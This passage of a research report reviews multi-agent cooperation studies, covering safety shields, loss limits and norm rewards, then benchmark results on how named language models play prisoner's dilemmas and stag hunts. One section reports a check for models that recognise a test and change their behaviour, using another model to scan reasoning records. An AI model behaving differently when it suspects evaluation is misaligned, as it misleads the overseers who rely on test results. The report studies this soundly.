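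A limit on the agent's expected loss with its actual partner is more permissive. Against a partner that hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag yields 4q on average, which reaches the guaranteed 2 when q is one half. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes a family of methods that bound a policy's expected cost in this way, so individual violations remain possible. An agent under such a limit may hunt stag with a partner it already trusts to do the same, but it cannot build that trust by hunting stag first.

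Constraints can also keep agents from learning that cooperation benefits them. Aydeniz et al. observed, as Amato reports, that constraining agents suppresses the exploration they need to discover coordinated behaviour. They addressed this by giving agents a bonus for visiting new situations.

### Loss limits over a whole match

In repeated play, a designer can limit the total loss over a match instead of the loss in each round. In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, Tit for Tat loses P − S = 1 against a permanent defector, all of it in the first round, so a limit of 1 on the total loss is enough to permit Tit for Tat.

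The same budget is enough against any other partner. To exploit Tit for Tat a second time, the partner must first cooperate while Tit for Tat defects. Tit for Tat gets 5 points in that round, which is more than it loses the next time it is exploited. At w = 0.9, the agent risks 1 point for the chance to earn 30 instead of 10. A separate limit on each round would forbid the first cooperative move, so the agent would lose that chance.

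However, a player that forgives a quarter of all defections loses another 0.25 a round on average to a permanent defector, so its losses will exceed any fixed budget if the match is long enough.

In the stag hunt, Tit for Tat needs a budget of 2 against a partner that always hunts hare, and some partners can make it exceed any budget. Against a partner that always makes the opposite move, Tit for Tat alternates between payoffs of 0 and 3, so every two rounds it falls another point behind the 2 a round that hunting hare guarantees. A selfish partner has no reason to play this way, because it also averages only 1.5, but a faulty one might. The agent could stay within its budget by hunting stag only when another loss of 2 would not exceed it.

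### What most multi-agent shields prevent

Designers often enforce strict constraints with a shield, a component that removes unsafe actions from an agent's options or makes the agent less likely to choose them. In multi-agent learning, "unsafe" usually refers to events such as collisions or entering a restricted area. Amato notes that discussions of AI safety use a broader meaning, which includes harm from AI systems that fail to coordinate. A shield that prevents collisions doesn't prevent defection unless defecting involves a collision.

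*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) illustrates shielding with two agents on a small grid. If one agent stays still and the other is about to step onto its square, the shield makes the second agent stay put and penalizes it. The shield changes the moves of as few agents as possible. In tests on six problems, it kept the agents safe throughout training without making their final policies worse.

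Changing as few moves as possible would not determine whether a shield produces cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose the safety rule is that nobody may hunt the stag alone, and one agent chooses stag while the other chooses hare. The shield can make the outcome safe by changing either move. Changing hare to stag gives both players 4, while changing stag to hare gives both 2, and the safety rule allows either correction.

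A different problem arises when each agent has its own shield. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The team earns most when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each shield permits only moves that are safe whatever the other agent does, both agents must choose 0 and the team cannot reach its best outcome. If the second agent's shield commits it to 0, the first agent can safely choose 1.

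The strict loss limit also fails in the stag hunt because it has to hold whatever the partner does. If both shields committed their agents to stag, neither agent would risk hunting stag alone. Adalat and colleagues study teams that pursue a common objective, and their method certifies all the commitments together before the agents rely on them. Agents with different owners would need a binding agreement to get the same assurance.

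### How a probabilistic shield changes a policy

*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) uses shields to produce cooperation directly. The paper defines safety as satisfying a set of formal rules, which may describe social norms or equilibria as well as harm. The shields are short programs in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities. They build on a method that Yang, Marra and De Raedt developed for single agents.

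The program gives each action a probability of being safe. The shield then changes the agent's policy as follows:

new probability of an action = old probability × (safety of the action) / (average safety of the old policy)

Suppose an agent hunts stag with probability 0.2, and the program rates stag 0.9 safe and hare 0.3 safe. The average safety of its policy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

| Move | Old probability | Safety | Product | New probability |
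|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Hare | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

The agent still hunts hare more often than stag, but the average safety of its policy rises to 0.56. If the program gave hare a safety of 0, the agent would hunt stag with certainty, however small its earlier probability of hunting stag. Chatterji and Acar prove that shielded agents are at least as safe as the same agents without shields. This guarantee holds on average, not at every step, and "safe" means only that the agents follow the rules in the program.

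A partial shield of this kind would affect the two games differently. With these ratings, two agents that start out hunting stag half the time would do so three-quarters of the time. In the running stag hunt example, this takes them above 2/3, and ordinary learning then leads them to hunt stag. In the dilemma, the shield also raises cooperation to three-quarters, but the agents still gain by defecting. Learning therefore pushes their probability of cooperating before shielding towards zero, and the shielded probability falls with it. Chatterji and Acar's training method includes a separate penalty for unsafe policies, which could prevent this if it were large enough to outweigh the gain from defection.

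### Shields that forbid hare or stopping

Chatterji and Acar first tested a stag hunt with independent learners that used PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Each player received 5 if both hunted stag and 2 if both hunted hare. They describe an equilibrium in which both players hunt stag 60% of the time and receive 2.6 on average, which implies T = 3 and S = −1. One shield forbade hunting hare, and another was meant to guide the agents to the 60% equilibrium. They averaged the results over five training runs.

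| Shield | Reward per round | Cooperation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Forbids hare | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Aims for 60% stag | 2.57 | 0.58 |

The critical belief in this game is 0.6, but an untrained network usually chooses each of two moves about half the time, so it is not surprising that the unshielded agents ended up hunting hare.

The agents that could not hunt hare had to hunt stag and earn 5, so their perfect cooperation score is also unsurprising. The score is the average probability that an agent follows the shield's rule against hunting hare, so any agent with that shield scores 1 without learning anything. A shield that forbids defection would make two agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Chatterji and Acar prove that a shield can force an agent to make a chosen move in each situation of any game, so a shield could also force agents to defect.

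The result for the 60% shield is harder to explain. According to the paper's appendix, the shield rates a move as less safe the further its share of the agent's last 50 moves is from the target. With two moves, these distances are always equal. For example, an agent that has hunted stag 80% of the time is 20 points above the 60% target for stag and 20 points below the 40% target for hare. Equal ratings cancel out in the formula and leave the policy unchanged, so the result probably depends on a detail of the code that the definition omits.

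A shield could still help select an equilibrium in the stag hunt. Once both agents hunt stag, neither gains by switching to hare, so their designer might be able to remove the shield after training without losing cooperation. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would break down as soon as the agents could again learn to defect. Under Chatterji and Acar's definition of safe learning, the rules also apply after training. Their results compare agents with and without a shield, but do not show whether agents would keep hunting stag after the shield was removed.

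In the next game, Centipede, two players decide whether to continue or stop while a pot of money grows. A player who stops takes slightly more than half of the pot. If both continue for all 50 steps, they split the pot equally and earn 100.5 each. A player who expects its partner to stop on the next turn does better by stopping first.

Unshielded PPO agents earned 42 on average, and the results varied widely between runs. Q-learners that explored with random moves at a set rate earned about 35. When both agents choose at random, they both continue only a quarter of the time, so they reach the fifth step in one game out of 256 and rarely see the larger rewards. A shield that forbade stopping left the agents only one move, as in the stag hunt, and every type of agent earned 100.5.

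### More freedom in the Markov stag hunt

The shielded agents had more to learn in a grid version of the stag hunt. Chatterji and Acar built their own version of Peysakhovich and Lerer's game because the original code was not public, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. Two agents moved on a five-by-five grid for 200 steps. Each agent got 10 points when both reached the stag together, got 2 for harvesting a plant, and lost 2 for reaching the stag alone. The stag stayed still until an agent reached it, then reappeared elsewhere.

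The weak shield steered the agents onto the stag only when both were next to it. The strong shield also steered an agent towards the stag from anywhere on the grid and made it wait there for its partner.

| Average per game | No shield | Weak shield | Strong shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stags caught | 0.09 | 12.8 | 77.3 |
| Plants harvested | 18.7 | 18.7 | 11.3 |
| Penalties for hunting alone | 5.5 | 14.3 | 11.1 |
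| Reward per agent | 13.7 | 68.5 | 386.9 |

The rewards match these counts only if each joint hunt is counted twice, once for each agent, so agents with the strong shield probably completed about 39 joint hunts. Their success is weak evidence about learning, because the strong shield is a hand-written strategy for the game. The weak shield provides better evidence because its agents had to find their own way to the stag. Once they did, the shield made a successful hunt likely. This addresses the exploration problem in Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments, where agents learned to avoid the stag before they learned to hunt it. But the effect was uneven, with a standard deviation of 7.4 stags around the average of 12.8.

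Agents with the weak shield were safer by the shield's definition, but they also received more than twice as many penalties for hunting alone as unshielded agents. A limit set at the unshielded agents' 5.5 penalties per game would have ruled out the behaviour that earned five times as much reward.

### Constraining only some of the players

Chatterji and Acar also claim that shielded agents can influence unshielded ones. They tested this in a public goods game, where each player either keeps its money or puts it into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players. With five players, contributing wastes money if the multiplier is below 1 and is the selfish choice if it is above 5. Between 1 and 5, the group gains from every contribution but the contributor loses, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

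The multiplier varied between rounds around a fixed average. From zero to all five agents had a shield that forced them to contribute. When the average multiplier was between 1 and 5, both cooperation and total reward rose with the number of shielded agents.

Both would have risen even if the shielded agents had influenced nobody. If k of n agents have to cooperate, average cooperation is at least k/n. To measure any influence on the others, we have to take out the forced moves:

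cooperation among unshielded agents = (n × average cooperation − k) / (n − k)

If three of five agents have to cooperate and average cooperation is 60%, the other two never cooperate. An average of 80% would mean those two cooperate half the time.

The table shows the rewards players would receive if the unshielded agents never contributed. Each player starts with 1 unit of money. The first three columns of rewards use a multiplier of 2.5, and the last uses 0.5.

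| Agents forced to contribute | Each forced agent | Each other agent | Group average | Group average, multiplier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With a multiplier of 2.5, each forced contributor raises the group's average payoff, but a single forced contributor ends up with half of what it would have had if nobody had contributed. Forced contributors come out ahead only when there are at least three of them, and free riders always earn more than they do. With a multiplier of 0.5, every forced contribution makes the group poorer. Chatterji and Acar also found that reward fell as they shielded more agents when the average multiplier was 0.5.

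Their better evidence of influence comes from comparing groups with the same number of shielded agents. In some groups each agent had its own neural network, while in others all five shared one. Groups with a fully shared network cooperated at least as much as the others, and the forced moves cannot explain any extra cooperation. The unshielded agents in these groups contributed because training the shielded agents changed the network they all used, not because they were responding to their partners' good behaviour. They contributed even when this lowered their own rewards. The effect depends on one designer training all the agents together, which rival companies would be unlikely to allow.

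The same caution applies to the grid stag hunt with five agents, where the number of stags caught rose with the number of shielded agents. If two hunters were still enough for a catch, as in the two-agent version, two shielded agents could catch stags without help from the rest. Here too, fully shared networks had the largest effect, but without any shields, even groups that shared a network avoided the stag.

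In a two-player version of the public goods game, a more flexible shield favoured contributing if the average multiplier so far was at least 1. Chatterji and Acar describe it as guiding agents to the equilibrium of the average game. But when the average multiplier is between 1 and 2, that game is a prisoner's dilemma whose only equilibrium is for both players to keep their money, so the shield imposes cooperation instead of guiding them to the equilibrium.

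Contributing consistently can make little difference to reward. In this version of the game, each player had 2 units of money, and the multiplier had a standard deviation of 1. With an average multiplier of 1.5, two agents that always contributed would each earn 3.00 a round, while two selfish agents that contributed only when the multiplier exceeded 2 would each earn 3.01. This fits the reported result that shielded agents cooperated more consistently than unshielded ones and earned at least as much reward.

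### Why a one-sided rule works in only one of the games

A designer who controls only one agent has to consider how the other agent will respond. If the constrained agent always cooperates, the other agent's gradient from the first section reduces to R − T. In the stag hunt example this is +1, so a selfish learner learns to hunt stag, and both agents get 4. In the prisoner's dilemma example it is −2, so the learner learns to defect, and it gets 5 while the constrained agent gets 0.

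This difference holds for every stag hunt and every prisoner's dilemma, because R is larger than T in the stag hunt and smaller than T in the prisoner's dilemma. A stricter rule does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the partner learns to defect faster when the agent cooperates more. In the stag hunt, a shield that makes the agent hunt stag with a probability above 2/3 is enough for the partner to learn to hunt stag too.

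A conditional norm can protect the agent in a repeated dilemma. Suppose the agent must cooperate after its partner cooperates, but otherwise chooses the action with the highest reward in the current round. It then defects after its partner defects, so it plays Tit for Tat after the first round. The table shows the average rewards per round in a long match between this agent and a selfish learner that adjusts a single probability of cooperating.

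| Constraint on the agent | Stag hunt (agent, partner) | Dilemma (agent, partner) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict loss limit in every round | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Always cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Cooperate after cooperation, defect after defection | 4, 4 from most starting points | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, the conditional norm is slightly less reliable than the cooperation rule. If the partner hunts stag with probability p and Tit for Tat copies it, the partner's average payoff is 3p² − p + 2, which rises with p only when p is above 1/6. A partner that starts below 1/6 learns to hunt hare, because on the rare occasions it hunts stag, Tit for Tat is usually still copying its previous choice of hare. An agent that always hunts stag would teach this partner to hunt stag, but it would lose more than Tit for Tat if the partner never learned.

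### Rewards for following a norm

A designer can reward an agent for following a norm instead of blocking moves. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) bases several such rewards on ideas from moral philosophy. Pairs of Q-learners played 10,000 rounds of one game and could see both players' last moves. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and the stag hunt had R = 5, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. An agent with a moral reward tried to maximise that reward instead of the game's payoff. The table's last column gives the behaviour that each reward favours in a single round of either game.

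| Type of agent | Reward | Favoured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of both players' payoffs | Always cooperate |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | Cooperate after cooperation, either move after defection |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between payoffs) / (sum of payoffs) | Match the partner's move |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Always cooperate |

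The utilitarian reward is equivalent to prosociality with α = 0.5. The kindness reward acts as a cooperation rule, so a selfish partner can exploit a kind agent in the dilemma. An equality agent gets 1 when both players make the same move and 0.4 otherwise. It avoids exploitation if it can predict its partner's move, but it does not prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Tennant and colleagues also combined equality and kindness with equal weights. The combined reward is 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting against a defector, so cooperating is again better against any partner, and the agent loses the protection that equality alone provides.

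The deontological agent follows a conditional norm, but its reward does not encourage it to retaliate. After its partner defects, it gets 0 whichever move it makes. If it then chooses at random, a partner that always defects gets 4 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 3. Mutual cooperation also gives 3, so the partner has no reason to cooperate. With the payoffs of the running dilemma, the partner could do better than mutual cooperation by defecting every other round.

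Two deontological agents can also defect forever without breaking the norm, because neither ever defects against a cooperator. If both choose at random whenever the norm allows either action, they move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation in fewer than three rounds on average, and the norm then requires them to keep cooperating.

Adding the norm to the agent's own payoff would solve the retaliation problem. In the example prisoner's dilemma, an agent that considers only the current round gains at most 2 by defecting. A penalty of more than 2 for defecting after its partner cooperated would therefore make it cooperate in those rounds, but it would still defect after its partner defected.

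### Norm-based rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied the same approach to a language model. They used PPO to train Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. One norm again forbade defecting against a cooperator. The model's partner was either a fixed Tit for Tat program or another language model that was also learning.

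Tit for Tat is a weak test of this norm. If the model always defects, Tit for Tat defects too after the first round, so the model can no longer break the norm. A model can therefore earn a nearly perfect moral reward while the pair stays in mutual defection. A partner that cooperates more often, whatever the model does, would better test whether the model has learned to resist the temptation to defect.

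Whether a norm learned in one game carries over to other situations is also uncertain. *MoralReason* (2025) studied a related kind of transfer by training models on written moral dilemmas and testing them on dilemmas unlike those used in training. Utilitarian training raised the paper's measure of agreement with the intended moral theory by 0.757 to 0.964, while deontological training raised it by 0.450 to 0.657. Rule-based reasoning therefore seems harder to transfer, although answering a dilemma is a different task from playing against a partner that responds.

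Another approach is to train the model on examples of the desired choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move one after the other. The examples were the calculated best choices for either a selfish player or a "homo moralis", a type from economics that gives some weight to what it would earn if the other player acted as it does.

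In the running examples, a moral weight of 0.25 lowers the critical belief in the stag hunt from 0.67 to 0.44, but the agent still defects in the dilemma. With a weight above 0.5, it cooperates in both games whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner can exploit it in the dilemma. In its review of earlier studies, *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) similarly concludes that ethical constraints can encourage language models to cooperate but may also make them easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

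## How language models play the two games

Tennant and colleagues trained a language model to follow a norm in the prisoner's dilemma. Most studies instead test released models without training them on the games. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 such models on the AI risk scenarios mentioned in the first section. The newest of these models came out in December 2025, so the results do not cover later models.

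### How GT-HarmBench works

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios. For each pairing of a risk with a game, it wrote two accounts of about 300 words, one from each player's point of view, and gave each action a label and each outcome a payoff. It was instructed not to use game-theory terms such as "payoff" in the accounts. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister chooses between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them faster, while a rival state makes the same choice.

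GPT-5.1 then scored each scenario from 0 to 10 for realism and for how clearly it fitted the intended game. The researchers kept those that scored at least 8 on both, which left 490 of 501 prisoner's dilemmas but only 317 of 485 stag hunts, so clear stag hunts seem to be harder to write.

A program confirmed that the payoffs in every remaining dilemma and stag hunt were ranked correctly. Two members of the research team sorted 30 scenarios by game from the text alone and agreed on 26. This human check matters more than the program's because the models see only the story in the main test, but 30 scenarios across six games is a small sample.

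The stag hunts differ slightly from the running example because GPT-5.1's instructions made T smaller than P, so a hare hunter earns less when the partner hunts stag than when the partner also hunts hare. Lowering T from 3 to 1 in the running example would reduce the critical belief p* from 2/3 to 2/5, so these scenarios may give players more reason to hunt stag.

Each model answers once for each role, without any message from the other player. The score is the share of scenarios in which the two answers together give the highest total payoff, which happens when both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma or both hunt stag in the stag hunt. A model that chose at random would score 25%. The models recommend an action to someone else, so the scores may not carry over to models that act on their own.

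### Results in the two games

Models reached the best outcome in 61% of scenarios across all six games in the benchmark. The table gives the results for the two games in this report. The last column is the share of stag hunts in which both players hunted hare, calculated by subtracting the share in which both hunted stag from the share that ended in either equilibrium.

| Model | Dilemma: both cooperate | Dilemma: both defect | Stag hunt: both stag | Stag hunt: both hare |
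|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 1% | 70% | 19% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 9% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 21% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 27% | 55% | 21% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 14% | 39% | 33% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 20% | 64% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 5% | 72% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 91% | 20% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 76% | 31% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 53% | 85% | 3% |
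| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 6% | 84% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 4% | 79% | 9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 40% | 85% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 65% | 26% | 30% |
| Average | 47% | 32% | 57% | 19% |

In the remaining scenarios, the model answered differently for the two roles or gave an answer that the researchers' program could not read. Unreadable answers were rare for most models but affected more than a fifth of Qwen3 30B's scenarios across the benchmark, so its low scores are partly due to formatting.

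Chance explains little of the difference between models. The researchers ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 scenarios, and a model's overall score typically varied by less than two percentage points between runs. They could not repeat the runs for Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro because the providers had withdrawn both models.

### Why a model can do well in only one of the games

Across the 15 models, mutual cooperation scores in the two games have a correlation of about 0.54, so a model's score in one game is only a rough guide to its score in the other.

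Gemini 3 Flash cooperates with itself in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas but hunts stag with itself in 85% of stag hunts. A selfish player who trusted its partner would behave similarly, since it would defect against a cooperator in the dilemma and join one in the stag hunt. Grok 4.1 Fast does badly in both games, as a selfish player with little trust would.

Claude 4.5 Opus's choices are harder to explain. It cooperates in nearly every prisoner's dilemma but chooses hare in about a quarter of its stag hunt answers. Self-interest cannot produce this pattern. Concern for the partner is not a good explanation either, because in the running stag hunt, an agent that weighs both rewards equally hunts stag if it thinks its partner is at least 17% likely to do the same.

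The stories probably explain some of the pattern. In the dilemmas that Cobben and colleagues print in full, the cooperative choice is also the responsible one, such as delaying an unsafe release, reporting a data breach or respecting a patient's consent. A model that tends to recommend caution would choose it even without taking the other player into account. In a stag hunt, hare is the safe choice, so the same tendency would lower the model's score.

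Testing a model against itself also doesn't show how it does with other partners. Because each scenario is played only once and doesn't say who the partner is, the researchers could pair answers from different models. Mixed pairs scored 13 percentage points lower in the dilemma and 7 points lower in the stag hunt.

Claude 4.5 Opus lost 44 points in the dilemma, the most of any model. If it were paired with Grok 4.1 Fast, it would cooperate while Grok defected in roughly nine dilemmas out of ten. A perfect score in self-play would therefore not show that a model's advice protects the person it advises.

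### Taking away the story

Cobben and colleagues also gave 14 of the models the same games as bare payoffs, with the actions labelled A and B. The table shows how often both players cooperated or hunted stag, calculated from the reported changes.

| Model | Dilemma, story | Dilemma, payoffs only | Stag hunt, story | Stag hunt, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 0% | 70% | 90% |
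| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 0% | 72% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 31% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 72% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 20% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 84% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 0% | 85% | 38% |
| Average of 14 models | 50% | 3% | 59% | 48% |

Without the stories, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma almost disappeared. Claude 4.5 Opus went from cooperating in nearly every scenario to never cooperating with itself, so its high score depended on the stories, not on a general willingness to cooperate in games with these payoffs. Both Claude models also hunted stag more often, which fits the idea that the stories had made them cautious.

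Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B chose stag much less often without the story. They may have been responding more to the story's wording than to its incentives. In a separate test of whether models could find a game's equilibria, Llama 3.3 70B scored 47%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 88% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In another condition, the models saw the payoffs along with the story, which made some of them less cooperative. Scores in the dilemma and in chicken, where mutual aggression is the worst outcome, fell by an average of 10.6 points. Most of the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two smaller models lost 15 to 30 points, accounting for much of the fall, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

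The order of the options also matters, at least in games where the players only need to make the same choice. In such a game, a model playing both roles made the same choice in each 85% of the time when both roles saw the options in the same order. Random ordering lowered this rate by 10.5 points on average, because some models tended to pick the first option. The rate fell by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

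### Recognising the game or the test

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model might repeat a familiar answer instead of working out what to do. Leaving out the game's name does not prevent this. When asked to identify the games, Gemini 3 Flash was right 97% of the time and GPT-5.1 96%.

However, recognizing the game does not determine whether a model cooperates. Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified 91% of the games and Grok 4.1 Fast identified 90%, but when each played with itself, Claude cooperated in 75% of dilemmas and Grok in 2%. Llama 3.2 3B identified only 11% of the games and still cooperated in 77% of dilemmas. Familiarity with the game may matter more when a model sees only the payoffs, since the textbook answer to a one-shot dilemma is to defect.

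A model might also behave better because it suspects a test. To check for this, Cobben and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read 2,666 records of reasoning from ten models. Claude flagged nine records (0.34%), seven of them from dilemmas, as showing that the model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour. This makes it unlikely that test recognition stated in the reasoning explains the results. The check cannot rule out unstated recognition, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and only summaries of the reasoning were available for five of the models.

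### The reasons models give

Cobben and colleagues had another model classify 12,255 records of reasoning from Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2. When a decision led to the best joint outcome, arguments about the player's own payoff were 27 percentage points less common than when it did not. Appeals to total welfare were 21 points more common, appeals to fairness or the worst-off party 13 points more, and concerns about AI safety 10 points more.

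Two human experts labelled 60 of the records without knowing the outcomes, and all eight differences between the groups went in the same direction. But the comparison mixes four models and six games. Claude 4.5 Opus reasoned about total welfare and AI safety at the highest rates and also cooperated most, so some of these differences may only be differences between Opus and the other models. The stated reasons may also follow from the choice instead of causing it.

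In a stag hunt, arguing from one's own payoff can also lead a player who trusts its partner to the best outcome.

### Changing the scenario

Cobben and colleagues tested five interventions on six models by adding a few sentences to each scenario. In the table, "cooperate" means the action a player takes in the outcome that is best for both players together. The last two columns show what a selfish player who believes the added text should do in this report's running examples.

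| Intervention | What the text adds | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The partner says it will cooperate | Still defect | Hunt stag |
| Contract | The partner must cooperate or pay a penalty | Still defect | Hunt stag |
| Mediator | A trusted mediator advises the player to cooperate | Still defect | Hunt stag only if the partner is likely to |
| Penalty | A player who does not cooperate is fined | Cooperate if the fine is above 2 | Hunt stag if the fine is above 2 |
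| Payment | The partner pays the player to cooperate | Cooperate if the payment is above 2 | Hunt stag if the payment is above 2 |

Each of the five interventions had four versions, written in conversational, formal, trust-building or moral language. All five interventions raised the average score over the six games from a baseline of 62%. The mediator helped most, adding 31 percentage points, and the contract helped least, adding 3.

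This ranking is the opposite of what the incentives would suggest. A recommendation changes no payoffs, so a selfish player should ignore it in the dilemma, while a large enough fine makes cooperation that player's best choice. The researchers also chose the mediator's recommendation in advance, and it was the action that led to the best joint outcome. The mediator's success therefore mainly shows that the models follow advice from a trusted source. It is little evidence of how they would respond to a mediator whose advice was mistaken or served someone else's interests.

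The contract raised crashes in chicken from 6% of scenarios to 38%, and the message raised them to 26%. Each player learned that the other was going to swerve, and a player does best by going straight if the other will swerve, so models often went straight. A selfish player gains by exploiting such a promise in chicken and in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in a stag hunt.

The interventions changed some models far more than others. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31 points on average, while GPT-5 Mini gained only 4. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest average score with interventions, at 91%.

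### Ten rounds with the same partner

Players cannot reciprocate in the one-shot scenarios, but they can in repeated games. Affonso compared 25 models in such games, using the prompt format from a smaller, earlier study by Akata and co-authors. Each prompt explained the payoffs in words, labeled the actions with neutral letters such as J and F, and listed all earlier rounds. It also stated the total number of rounds, usually ten.

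Sixteen of the models, mostly smaller ones, played each other, themselves and fixed programs such as Tit for Tat. The nine larger models played only fixed programs, with one match for each combination of game and program. Affonso then averaged cooperation over four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and six other games, including games about contributing to a common pot and using a shared resource.

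| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperates | After partner defects | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 100% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 100% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 89.7% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0% |
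| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 12.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

For comparison, Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37% among people in one-shot dilemmas. In the last round of repeated dilemmas with a known end, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 plays much like Tit for Tat, but its small departures from that strategy would gradually reduce cooperation. Two players who began by cooperating and then followed its average response rates would cooperate in about 76% of moves over ten rounds, but the rate would fall towards 38% in a very long match. They would forgive only one defection in about 22, far below the best level of about one in three calculated earlier for the running dilemma.

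Models that otherwise behave similarly differ in the last round, when nobody can punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro always defected in that round, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but he also says that it may not reason backwards from the end of the game. A model that cooperates in the last round is a safer partner there but is also easier to exploit.

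Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected, the opposite tendency to Tit for Tat. A partner that learned from experience would therefore learn to defect.

### Why the overall rates are hard to compare

The models in Affonso's study did not all face the same partners. Claude Opus 4.6 played only fixed programs, and its partners had cooperated in 72% of the rounds it responded to. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also played other language models, and its partners had cooperated in 50% of the rounds it responded to. The models' response rates imply that if both had faced partners that cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku about 37%. The gap would shrink from 32 percentage points to 12. This adjustment may overcorrect, since a model that cooperates more also gets more cooperation from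 programs like Tit for Tat.

Two versions of the dilemma also break the condition 2R > T + S from the first section. Both have R = 3 and S = 0, with T = 7 in one and T = 6 in the other. Players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 a round in the first version and 3 in the second, compared with 3 from constant cooperation, but the study would record them as cooperating only half the time.

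Affonso's main measure in the stag hunt is how often the two players make the same choice. He found that this rate varied little between models, from 62% to 85% over six coordination games. One of these games is this report's running example of the stag hunt, and another is a riskier version with a critical belief of 3/4. But two players who both hunt hare also make the same choice, so the rate does not measure how often the models reached the better equilibrium. Cobben and colleagues count only joint stag hunting, and their scores range from 20% to 85%.

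The two studies also rank models differently in the games where defection pays. GPT-5 Mini cooperated with itself in 66% of the one-shot dilemmas told as stories, but Affonso recorded only 6% cooperation in repeated games with neutral labels. The corresponding figures were 84% and 20% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 18% and 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude 4.5 Opus never cooperated with itself in a one-shot dilemma without a story, but it cooperated 70% of the time in repeated games. These figures measure slightly different things, since the first study counts pairs of choices and the second counts single moves. Still, the differences are too large and too varied to treat cooperativeness as a fixed trait of a model.

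### When models write the strategies

Instead of asking a model for each move, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked it to write whole strategies for the repeated dilemma, following a method by Willis and co-authors. The study tested four models, each with three styles of prompt:

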